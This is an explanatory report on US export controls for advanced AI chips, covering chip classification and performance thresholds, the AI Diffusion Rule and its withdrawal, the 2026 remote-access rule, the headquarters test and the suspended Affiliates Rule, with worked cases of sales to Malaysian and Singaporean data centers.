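# Targeted export enforcement for AI: chip diversion, rented computing power and data centers across borders

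## How export controls on AI chips work

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to a foreign country or customer. Since October 2022, the United States has applied such controls to the chips used to train and run advanced AI systems. Other governments have chip rules too, but American law matters most because nearly every maker of advanced chips depends on American design software or manufacturing technology, and the United States claims authority over the resulting chips wherever they are.

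Governments control chip exports because advanced AI requires so many chips. To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through it and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers. Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers, which specialized chips do in parallel. The developer of a leading model links thousands of these chips together in data centers, and serving the finished model to users takes more. Chips are also easier to control than published ideas or copied programs, which customs officers can't stop, because servers are heavy, expensive and countable, and only a few companies make the chips inside them.

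The American agency in charge is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. When it overhauled the first chip controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) named weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and high-tech surveillance as its concerns. AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of all of these, and China, in the agency's account, wants such models in order to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. The reasons in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also include cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation". (In that rule "super intelligence" stands for what others call AI, as it has in US government documents since an executive order of September 2026.)

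The controls faced a commercial objection from the start. A member of Congress told BIS that a constituent feared foreign chips, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that only one country imposes. It narrowed one broad provision in response, and in the same 2023 rule extended the chip controls to more countries.

### The law behind the rules

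The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the legal basis for US export controls on AI chips. It authorizes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to regulate the movement of items under US jurisdiction, keep a list of controlled items and require licenses for them, according to a January 2026 BIS rule (Federal Register, 2026). BIS does so through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with civilian and military uses.

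The act also exempts BIS from the usual requirement to publish a draft rule and take comments before the rule takes effect. BIS often issues "interim final rules", which take effect before it collects comments. The rule on remote access to chips went on public display on November 16, 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026); comments are open until January 19, 2027.

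Companies complained about this speed after the first chip rule. BIS replied in 2023 that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. That is a good reason for haste, but haste also causes problems when rules are this intricate. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 version. BIS disagreed but simplified the chip thresholds.

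### Exports, reexports and in-country transfers

An export sends an item out of the United States, a reexport sends it from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer changes who uses it or what it is used for within the same foreign country.

If a manufacturer ships a server from California to a dealer in Singapore, the dealer sells it to a data center in Malaysia, and the data center later hands it to another Malaysian company, those steps are an export, a reexport and a transfer, and each may need its own license. Each company is responsible for its own step, so the dealer and the data center have to comply with US law even if neither is American. A transfer can also happen without the server moving. Morrison Foerster explain that under the November 2026 rule, a data center that switches its servers to a restricted use needs a license for the change, even if it had no part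 in the original sale.

BIS has long treated sending software abroad, or offering it for download there, as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS did not extend the term to remote access, where a foreign customer uses software or computing power on someone else's machine. The November 2026 rule narrows that gap.

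### How BIS classifies a chip

Whether a shipment needs a license depends first on what the item is. BIS assigns a classification number to each kind of item on its Commerce Control List. The first digit gives the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers, 5 for telecommunications and information security), and the letter gives the type (A for equipment, D for software, E for technology).

Advanced AI chips belong in 3A090. The entry turns on two quantities: total processing performance (TPP), which measures computing power, and performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimeters. The 2023 rule set these limits:

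| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Without the density test, a maker could sell smaller chips, each with a TPP under 4,800, and a buyer could combine more of them. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 on 300 square millimeters of silicon has a density of 8, so it falls under 3A090.a even though its TPP is below 4,800. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as those in gaming computers, are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on certain high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, under paragraph 3A090.c.

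Because few customers buy bare chips, entry 4A090 covers computers, circuit assemblies and components that contain at least one chip meeting the limits of 3A090.a. Some machines have their main classification under another entry. A server that encrypts data, for instance, may belong in 5A002, the entry for information security. A catch-all phrase originally brought such machines under the chip rules. In 2023 BIS replaced it with paragraphs ending in ".z" in nine entries, so a server that belongs in 5A002 and also meets the chip limits is now a 5A002.z item. The rules call everything covered by these provisions advanced computing items.

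### Working out total processing performance

The formula is short:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

The basic step in AI arithmetic is to multiply two numbers and add a third, D = A × B + C. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of these steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula includes a 2 because the industry customarily counts the multiplication and the addition separately. A maker's data sheet normally includes that doubling already, in which case its figure should not be doubled again. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. For a chip with several processing units, the totals are added together.

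Nvidia's H200 is a data-center chip that figures in much of the recent policy. Its data sheet (NVIDIA, 2023) lists an 8-bit speed of 3,958 trillion operations per second, with the footnote "With sparsity." Sparsity is a hardware shortcut that skips part of the work when enough of the numbers are zeros. BIS counts only dense arithmetic, in which the chip does every multiplication. The shortcut doubles the advertised speed, so the dense figure is 1,979 trillion. For the older H100, which has the same 8-bit speed, NVIDIA explicitly states that the figures are half as high without sparsity.

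The calculation is then 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The 16-bit figures give the same result. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second at that length, again with sparsity. Without sparsity, the figure is about 989.5 trillion, and 989.5 × 16 is 15,832. At 64 bits the chip performs 67 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of only 4,288. BIS uses the highest result when they differ, so the H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 threshold for 3A090.a.

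Anyone who missed the footnote and used the headline speed would get a TPP of 31,664, and the January 2026 rule made it easier to get a license for sales to China only for chips below 21,000. TPP also leaves out a good deal, including memory bandwidth. The H100 and the H200 have the same TPP, but according to NVIDIA the H200 moves data to and from memory at 4.8 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, which makes it noticeably faster at running large language models. The January 2026 rule has a separate limit for memory bandwidth of 6.5 terabytes per second, and the H200 is also under that limit.

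### Country groups and the Entity List

The next factor is the destination. The EAR sort countries into lettered groups, and the most important one for chips is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, which for export-control purposes includes Hong Kong. Macau is treated separately, so the chip rules often use the phrase "Macau or Country Group D:5". Many of these rules also apply to a company that is headquartered in one of those places, or whose ultimate parent is, even when the chips are going somewhere else.

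In 2023 BIS extended the license requirement for chips beyond group D:5 to groups D:1 and D:4, which list countries of concern for national security and missile technology. It left out countries that are also in A:5 or A:6, the groups for allies and close partners. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have applied the requirement worldwide, but BIS never enforced it. The November 2026 rule restores the earlier list and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning that chips go to an unauthorized destination, user or use.

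BIS uses the Entity List to restrict sales to particular companies, institutes and people. A seller needs a license to supply them, even for many items that an unlisted company in the same country could receive without one. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that in October 2023 BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, a total of thirteen entities. Their entries carry a "footnote 4" designation, which means that a foreign chip factory using US technology needs a license to send them the chips they designed. The restriction applies whether the listed company is the buyer, an intermediary or the final user, and it also covers chips that will go into equipment the company makes or has ordered.

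### How BIS decides on a license

A seller subject to a license requirement can still export if BIS and other agencies approve its application, which they review under a policy that BIS has announced in advance. Under a presumption of approval, the applicant can expect a license unless the agencies find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant must persuade the agencies to approve the license, and usually fails. In case-by-case review, the agencies judge each application on its facts, with no presumption either way. For some items, BIS also grants license exceptions, which let sellers export without applying for a license if they meet set conditions. The 2023 rule created an exception for certain less powerful data-center chips and for powerful consumer chips, provided the seller notifies BIS.

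The same chip can come under different policies depending on where it ships from and where it goes. Under the January 2026 rule, an H200 shipped from the United States to a user in China gets case-by-case review if the exporter meets a list of conditions. An H200 faces a presumption of denial if it ships to China from a third country or is bound for a Chinese company's operation outside China.

These policies affect whether companies apply for a license at all. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year from the January 2026 change alone, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. Counts of licenses granted or refused therefore don't include the sales that companies never tried to make.

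### A chip that never touches the United States

Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes an H200, and a dealer in Singapore buys it and resells it to a data center in Malaysia. Under the foreign direct product rule, US law applies to the resale even though the chip has never been in the United States and neither party is American.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out the full rule. For advanced computing items, the rule has two parts, and a chip is covered only if it meets both. The first part, which concerns the product, requires the chip to be on the list, as the H200 is, and to come from American technology in one of two ways. The chip may be the direct product of specified technology or software that is subject to the EAR, or it may come from a factory where some essential piece of equipment, which can be a testing machine, is itself the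 direct product of specified US technology or software. One such machine is enough, and in practice every factory that can make an H200 has them.

The second part concerns the destination, which has changed. Until 2025, the rule covered chips bound for the restricted country groups, or for companies with headquarters in D:5 or Macau, so it did not cover a sale from Singapore to an ordinary Malaysian company. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the revised rule applies when the seller knows that the chip is destined for anywhere in the world. The AI Diffusion Rule introduced that wording, and BIS kept it when it rescinded most of the rest of that rule in November 2026, which Morrison Foerster calls a major development.

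So the Singapore dealer is reselling an item subject to the EAR. To decide whether the dealer needs a license, BIS considers the item, the destination, the user and the use separately. Before November 19, 2026, BIS enforced no license requirement for Malaysia as a destination. Now the dealer has to apply to BIS for a license, unless the buyer belongs to a company headquartered in the United States and the dealer reports the sale. A dealer unsure how a chip was made can ask the supplier for a written certificate stating that the rule could apply to the chip. BIS publishes a model certificate but does not accept the certificate as a substitute for the dealer's other checks.

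## From rules about countries to rules about customers and uses

A license requirement can depend on where a chip is going, who the customer is, or what the customer will do with it. The destination is the easiest to establish, since it appears on the shipping papers. A seller may have to trace a chain of holding companies to a parent in another country to find out who the customer is. The use is the hardest to establish, because it happens after the sale and can change over time.

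Suppose three data centers in Malaysia each order 10,000 H200s. The first belongs to a Malaysian company and serves local banks. The second belongs to a subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company. The third has a Malaysian owner who plans to rent the chips to an AI developer in Beijing. A rule about destinations covers all three orders or none. A rule about customers can single out the second, but only a rule about use can cover the third without also covering the first.

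Lawyers often describe US policy as moving away from broad rules about countries. That is a fair reading of BIS's May 2025 announcement that it was dropping the AI Diffusion Rule, but it fits the rules BIS has enforced since 2022 much less well. When BIS dropped the rule, Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) described a shift toward "more tailored, risk-based controls", and Baker Botts' *U.S. AI Chip Policy* described a "more targeted approach".

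### The first chip rules, 2022 and 2023

In October 2022, BIS began requiring a license to send advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to China or to certain companies on the Entity List. The rule was based mainly on destination, but it also took use into account by restricting some less advanced items if the seller knew they were bound for a supercomputer or an advanced chip factory in China.

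The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on essentially the same scale as today's TPP and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rule included link speed because chips that train a model together constantly pass results to one another. But a designer could avoid the rule by lowering either number. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes per second, left their AI computing speed largely intact, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023, BIS removed link speed from the test, so slowing the links no longer exempted a chip. It also added performance density, which kept designers from avoiding the rule by using smaller chips.

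The 2023 rule also widened the list of countries and added a test of the customer. It required a license to supply these chips anywhere in the world to a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Country Group D:5 or Macau. None of the three Malaysian orders would have needed a license under the 2022 rule, provided that no buyer was on the Entity List, but the Chinese subsidiary's order needed one under the 2023 rule. BIS had no general rule against the third order until November 2026.

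In October 2024, BIS used a customer test to make sales easier by opening its Validated End-User program to data centers. An operator that accepted security conditions and passed a government review could then receive chips without a separate license for each shipment.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it.

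The earlier controls rested on a judgment that even a small number of advanced chips could help the military and intelligence services of certain countries. The new rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), addressed large numbers of chips everywhere else. In it, BIS reasoned that developers can train the most advanced models only on large clusters of chips, so a government that controls where the clusters go can influence who gets the models. BIS also cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls.

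The rule therefore required a license to send the most powerful chips, those in 3A090.a and the related entries, to any country. The weaker chips in 3A090.b stayed under the old country groups. BIS then divided the world into three groups, which became known as tiers.

The first tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose places where the government had taken steps against diversion and where BIS expected companies to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. A company both located and headquartered in this tier could buy chips without a license if it signed a certification promising not to pass the chips to outsiders, put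 them to prohibited uses, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a top model. A Polish company building a data center in Germany did not qualify, because Poland was outside the tier.

The bottom tier was Country Group D:5 and Macau, where the existing presumption of denial continued.

Everyone else was in the middle, well over a hundred countries. Buyers there had several ways to get chips, each with its own limit. The last column of this table converts the limits into H200s, at a TPP of 15,832 each:

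| Route for middle-tier buyers | Limit in TPP | About how many H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses, per country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same, if the government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| Approved national operator, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same operator in 2027 | 5.064 billion | 319,900 |

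Small orders needed no license, only a certification from the buyer and a notice to BIS. The exporter had to ship directly to the buyer, so a dealer in Singapore who bought chips for resale couldn't have used this route.

For larger orders, the seller applied for a license and attached a firm purchase order. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for that country reached 790 million TPP, and after that it would refuse. When critics talked about country caps, they usually meant this limit.

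But a data center company from a middle-tier country could apply to become a "national" validated end user, and its chips then didn't count toward the country's cap of 790 million. Several such companies could operate in one country, each with its own allowance. BIS set the allowances about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. So the country cap mainly limited buyers that BIS had not vetted, and a country with a few approved operators could have gone far beyond it.

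Companies from the first tier could become "universal" validated end users and build data centers anywhere outside D:5 and Macau with a single authorization. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in first-tier countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that tier. American companies also had to keep half in the United States. An American operator with a million H200s would have had to keep 500,000 there and could have placed up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one of them.

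One exception depended on how the chips would be used. License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) allowed private companies neither located nor headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau to receive chips for developing, producing or storing such products, but not for training AI models. BIS wanted to avoid disrupting the supply chain, in which half-finished chips and servers cross several borders before anyone runs a model on them.

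### The control on model weights

The rule also created classification 4E091, which covered the weights of certain AI models. Weights are the numbers a developer adjusts during training. Anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's permission and more easily remove its safeguards. Copying weights is also much faster than smuggling servers.

4E091 applied to models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations whose weights the developer had not published. BIS used training computation as a rough measure of ability because research had shown that, for a given design, models trained with more computation generally perform better. It did not control models below that threshold because they were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers. Running at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, 49,900 H200s would perform 10²⁶ operations in about two months, so a middle-tier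 country could have trained a model at the threshold within its ordinary cap if it had put all its chips in one cluster. BIS expected the frontier to advance and was trying to keep such countries behind it.

Sending covered weights abroad required a license, with a presumption of denial for most of the world. Companies headquartered in the first tier could store the weights in any country outside D:5 and Macau if they followed security rules. The control also applied to weights that foreign developers trained abroad on chips subject to US law, just as the foreign direct product rule applies to foreign-made chips.

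BIS left out open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It judged that their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of none that had reached 10²⁶ operations in training. Modest further training of an open model did not bring it under the control either. BIS also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open one, because it thought nobody would bother to steal them. The threshold for closed models would therefore have risen as open models improved.

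The weight control did not restrict remote use of a model. A customer in India could have used the most advanced American model through an app or a programming interface without a license, even though the developer might have needed one to store the weights on a server there. But BIS warned American cloud companies that if the US subsidiary of a company from outside the first tier rented their computing power to train a covered model, the weights would probably leave the country and the cloud company might share responsibility.

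### Objections and replies

AI companies, most notably Nvidia, opposed the rule, according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks. The law firm Miller & Chevalier lists allied governments and members of Congress among the other critics. The countries facing caps included India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, according to O'Melveny. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the first tier, although goods move freely among all of them.

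The Trump administration adopted these objections when it dropped the rule. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". BIS had also heard, after its first rule, the worry that foreign chips might replace American ones, and this was harder to dismiss when the controls covered the whole world.

BIS had answered some of this in advance. Companies in the 18 favored countries would see little change, small buyers elsewhere needed no license, and anyone could still use advanced models online. BIS expected only 800 additional submissions under the rule. It argued that there was some risk of theft or diversion even among close allies, and that a worldwide requirement would allow it to see where the chips were and attach conditions to risky sales.

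This defense is reasonable on the burden to ordinary buyers, and critics exaggerated when they described a hard ceiling on whole countries. The diplomatic objection is stronger, because BIS did rank countries. A government could double its cap by giving assurances, but BIS described no way for it to join the favored group. BIS also did not estimate how many chips Chinese companies had obtained through other countries. Sales to Chinese subsidiaries anywhere already required a license, so the case for covering everyone else depended heavily on how often sellers missed or ignored who the buyer was.

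### Eighteen months without enforcement

On May 13, 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that BIS would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would later publish a formal rescission and a replacement. The rules from before January 2025 remained in force (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025). Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted that BIS did not specifically mention the control on model weights.

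The announcement did not repeal the AI Diffusion Rule. The online version said Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while a PDF version said it had "initiated" one. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether Commerce should have submitted the announcement to Congress as a rule. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), GAO concluded that it should have. Commerce argued that it was only describing how it would use its discretion. GAO replied that a blanket promise not to enforce the licensing requirements changed what companies had to do, and that the promise was not preliminary. It also confirmed that the rule was still legally in effect a year after the announcement.

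An exporter who sent a large shipment of H200s to India without a license in June 2025 was therefore breaking a rule that was formally in effect, but that the agency had publicly said it would not enforce. Companies had to make what the law firm Pillsbury called "risk-based decisions for compliance".

The confusion spread to an older rule, the 2023 license requirement for companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau, which is the main rule against selling chips to Chinese companies outside China. BIS had moved this requirement from one section of the EAR to another when it drafted the AI Diffusion Rule. After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, some exporters asked whether the requirement still applied. About a year later, in May 2026, BIS issued guidance saying that it did (Holland & Knight, 2026).

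### The replacement that BIS withdrew

The government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda described a plan to rescind parts of the AI Diffusion Rule and create a "more streamlined framework" for exporting American AI technology, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Nobody outside the government knew what the new framework would contain. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed possibilities ranging from a stricter worldwide regime without tiers to controls aimed only at smuggling centers in Southeast Asia. By July 2025, Baker Botts was citing reports of draft restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand.

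On February 26, 2026, BIS sent a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) recounts that journalists obtained details of the draft, which would have required US approval for chip exports to anywhere in the world. License decisions would have depended on how much computing power a buyer wanted. The lowest level would have covered orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026) reports that even close allies would have had to invest in American data centers to buy large quantities.

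When the draft leaked, the Commerce Department said it would not return to the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous", The Edge Singapore reported. The reported draft did differ from that rule in sorting buyers by the size of their orders instead of ranking their countries. But it also revived worldwide licensing, and its investment condition would have been harder on Germany or Japan than anything in the Biden rule.

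BIS withdrew the draft on March 13, 2026 without giving a reason. An official told reporters that it "was always a draft and remains a draft", according to Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*. Three days later, another part of the Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai caution that the program was a separate initiative, not the next stage of the withdrawn rule.

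### Both directions at once

The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally issued in November 2026 repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide license requirement, the tiers and the control on model weights. It kept the manufacturing exception and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. It also added a test of use, under which a seller needs a license if it knows that the chips are for a data center that will supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS described this test as "a logical extension of existing controls", nearly the same phrase it had used for the AI Diffusion Rule.

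In the same document, BIS restored the license requirements for the 2023 country groups and added five countries, including Malaysia. The Secretary of Commerce can add more. BIS also warned that if a government tolerates evasion, its whole country could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the US export control system.

Sorted by what a license depends on, the main rules look like this:

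| Rule | Destination | Customer | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | China | Certain companies on the Entity List | Supercomputers and advanced chip factories in China |
| October 2023 | Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except close partners | Adds companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau, wherever they operate | Extends supercomputer and chipmaking controls to work for those companies |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Every country, in three tiers | Headquarters, plus advance approval of data center companies | Exempts chip manufacturing; limits rentals for training top models |
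| November 2026 | The 2023 groups plus five more countries | Keeps the headquarters test; exempts US companies in the five countries | Adds data centers that serve companies headquartered in D:5 or Macau |

The January 2026 rule eased sales of some chips to China, the main target of the controls, so it doesn't fit a simple trend either.

BIS has added tests of customer and use while keeping its tests of location. The rules that BIS enforced had a use test from 2022 and a headquarters test from 2023, and they now cover more countries than ever. The claim that regulators moved from broad to targeted restrictions therefore holds only if the starting point is the AI Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's description of controls that have expanded since 2022 "in fits and starts" is more accurate.

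All three Malaysian orders now need a license. The Chinese subsidiary's order needs one because of the subsidiary's parent company, and the order for the developer in Beijing needs one because of its intended use. If those two data centers were in Japan, the sellers would still have to apply for licenses. The order for the local banks needs a license only because the data center is in Malaysia.

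## Where the customer is headquartered

Since November 17, 2023, a seller of advanced computing items has needed a license if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, wherever the items are going. This headquarters test covers the Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia. When BIS added the test to section 744.23 of the EAR, it gave the example of a cloud provider headquartered in China that operates elsewhere.

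A company meets the test if either it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Shanghai, even if the other is in Amsterdam. The test does not mention the nationality of founders, managers or individual shareholders. BIS explained in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for “Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items”* (2023) that its worldwide controls leave out shipments into the United States, which are neither exports nor reexports. A Chinese company's data center in Virginia is therefore outside the test.

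The headquarters test made licenses harder to get where BIS already required them because of the destination. According to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*, the 2023 policy for groups D:1 and D:4 presumed approval for most buyers, but presumed denial if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in D:5 or Macau. A local bank in the United Arab Emirates could expect approval, while a Chinese bank's branch there could expect a refusal. Even for less powerful chips that qualified for a license exception, a seller to one of these buyers had to notify BIS and wait up to 25 days to learn whether it needed a license.

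### A year of doubt

BIS's original test applied only if the seller had "knowledge" that the chips were for such a company. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this is so. In January 2025, BIS moved the requirement for the stronger chips (3A090.a and the related entries) to section 742.6, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide license requirement. The requirement for the weaker 3A090.b chips stayed in section 744.23.

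Taken literally, BIS's May 2025 promise not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule therefore meant that a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary would have needed a license for the weaker chips but not for H200s.

BIS rejected that interpretation on May 31, 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. BIS wrote that the requirement had still applied to the stronger chips too, because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and the promise not to enforce that rule did not cover it. BIS's reading makes more sense, since the agency had no reason to free the stronger chips while controlling the weaker ones. But BIS took a year to publish it. Greenberg Traurig warns in *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* that some companies may have broken the rules inadvertently because the whole industry was confused.

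The requirement had continued from 2023, as BIS said, but it had also become stricter in the move. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* points out that section 742.6 imposes strict liability, so BIS can penalize a seller who did not know about the Chinese parent. A dealer deceived by a customer's forged ownership papers would have broken no rule by selling H200s in 2024, but could be liable for the same sale in 2026. For the weaker chips, BIS still had to show knowledge.

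### Chips already in place

If sellers had shipped chips without the necessary licenses, their customers could also be breaking the rules by using them. General Prohibition Ten of the EAR bars anyone from using, storing or servicing an item that they know was exported illegally. In the same guidance, BIS wrote that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide operators of data centers" who otherwise complied with the EAR to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing their chips.

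Baker McKenzie notes that BIS did not define a bona fide operator, and that several kinds of data center company might qualify. An independent landlord that houses a Chinese customer's servers seems a natural candidate. It is less clear whether a Chinese-owned operator that received the chips without a license qualifies. BIS did not exclude such operators, and if they qualify, the reprieve let the companies the test targeted keep their machines running. The reprieve did not cover new purchases, and Baker McKenzie advises operators to check the rules again whenever they take on clients or add capacity.

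BIS gave sellers no reprieve and referred readers to the section of the EAR on voluntary self-disclosure, under which a company that reports its own violation can usually expect a lighter penalty. Greenberg Traurig thinks this may be a sign of stricter enforcement to come. The referral is weak evidence of that, since it only tells readers where to find the procedure, but a company with doubtful sales from that year has good reason to review them.

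### The Affiliates Rule

BIS's Affiliates Rule is easy to confuse with the headquarters test, but it concerns who owns the customer. It extends the Entity List to companies that listed parties own. Before September 2025, BIS used a "legally distinct" standard, under which the restrictions covered a listed company's branches but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries, unless BIS listed those too. In the Federal Register (2025), BIS explained that listed companies could get around the restrictions by setting up new foreign companies, and that it had to keep issuing rules to add them to the list.

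From September 29, 2025, a foreign company counted as listed if listed parties owned at least 50 percent of it, directly or indirectly, alone or together. The Treasury Department has long used the same threshold for financial sanctions. In BIS's example, Company A and Company B are both on the Entity List. A owns 35 percent of Company C and B owns 15 percent, for a total of 50, so C comes under the stricter of its two owners' restrictions. If C owns half of Company D, D is restricted too. C's whole stake in D counts because C has reached the threshold, even though multiplying down the chain would give A and B a combined share of only 25 percent.

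BIS expected the main change to produce only 170 more license applications a year. Checking would have taken much more work than applying, because sellers had to investigate their customers' owners to find out whether they needed a license. A seller that knew a customer had a listed owner but didn't know the size of the owner's stake had to determine it, apply for a license or find an exception.

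| | Headquarters test | Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on | Where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered | How much of the company listed parties own |
| Relevant owners | Companies in D:5 or Macau, listed or not | Parties on the Entity List and certain other lists, from any country |
| Items | Advanced computing items | Whatever the owner's listing covers, sometimes everything under the EAR |
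| Ownership threshold | None stated | 50 percent, adding listed owners together |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Suspended through January 10, 2027 |

The Affiliates Rule lasted six weeks. The United States suspended it on November 10, 2025 as part of a trade deal, and in exchange China suspended new export controls on rare earths, according to Egan, Fisch and colleagues in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*. The suspension covers the affiliates of all listed companies, not only Chinese ones. In the meantime, BIS has gone back to the legally distinct standard, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*.

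The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended it through January 10, 2027, and the rule will return after that unless BIS acts again. China also extended the suspension of several of its own trade measures for another two months, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. Officials from the two countries had held a trade call a few days earlier.

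In November, ten days after BIS extended the suspension of its control on affiliates of listed companies, its remote access rule took effect. That rule applies the headquarters test to companies that rent computing power. So the United States has been willing to trade away the control on affiliates, at least for a time, while tightening the control on chips for Chinese companies in general.

### Four hard cases

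If a Singapore subsidiary has a parent in China, the seller needs a license to supply it with advanced chips, wherever it plans to install them and even if it has its own board and Singaporean staff. Since November 2026, the seller has also needed a license because of the destination if the chips are staying in Singapore. The Affiliates Rule matters for other goods. While BIS suspends it, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company can generally buy ordinary servers that its parent could not buy without a license.

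An AI developer founded in Beijing might set up a holding company in Singapore, transfer its whole business to it and move its chief executive there. On a literal reading, the developer is then outside the test, which depends on where a company is headquartered, not where it was founded. But BIS didn't define "headquartered" in section 744.23 or in the May 2026 guidance. If the engineers and most of the senior managers are still in Beijing, BIS could argue that the headquarters never moved. A seller can't tell from the text whether a company's headquarters is determined by its registered office, its place of management or the location of most of its staff.

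This question is likely to come up for more companies. *Chinese firms tap Singapore-Malaysia model to shed 'Made in China' label* (Shu 2026) describes a growing number of Chinese technology and chip companies that set up entities in Singapore and factories in Malaysia to loosen their association with China. A new Singapore entity makes no difference under the headquarters test unless the ultimate parent company also moves its headquarters out of China. The Affiliates Rule would restrict the relocated developer only if listed parties still owned at least half of it.

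**A joint venture with a 49 percent Chinese stake.** A Malaysian property group owns 51 percent of a data center company, and a Chinese cloud company owns the rest. In ordinary usage the Malaysian group is the parent, so the headquarters test does not apply. The license review policy in section 744.23 gives this reading some support. In it, BIS promised favorable treatment to companies from the United States and certain partner countries unless their majority owner was a company headquartered in D:5 or Macau. That suggests BIS saw majority ownership as the dividing line, but it put no percentage in the headquarters test itself.

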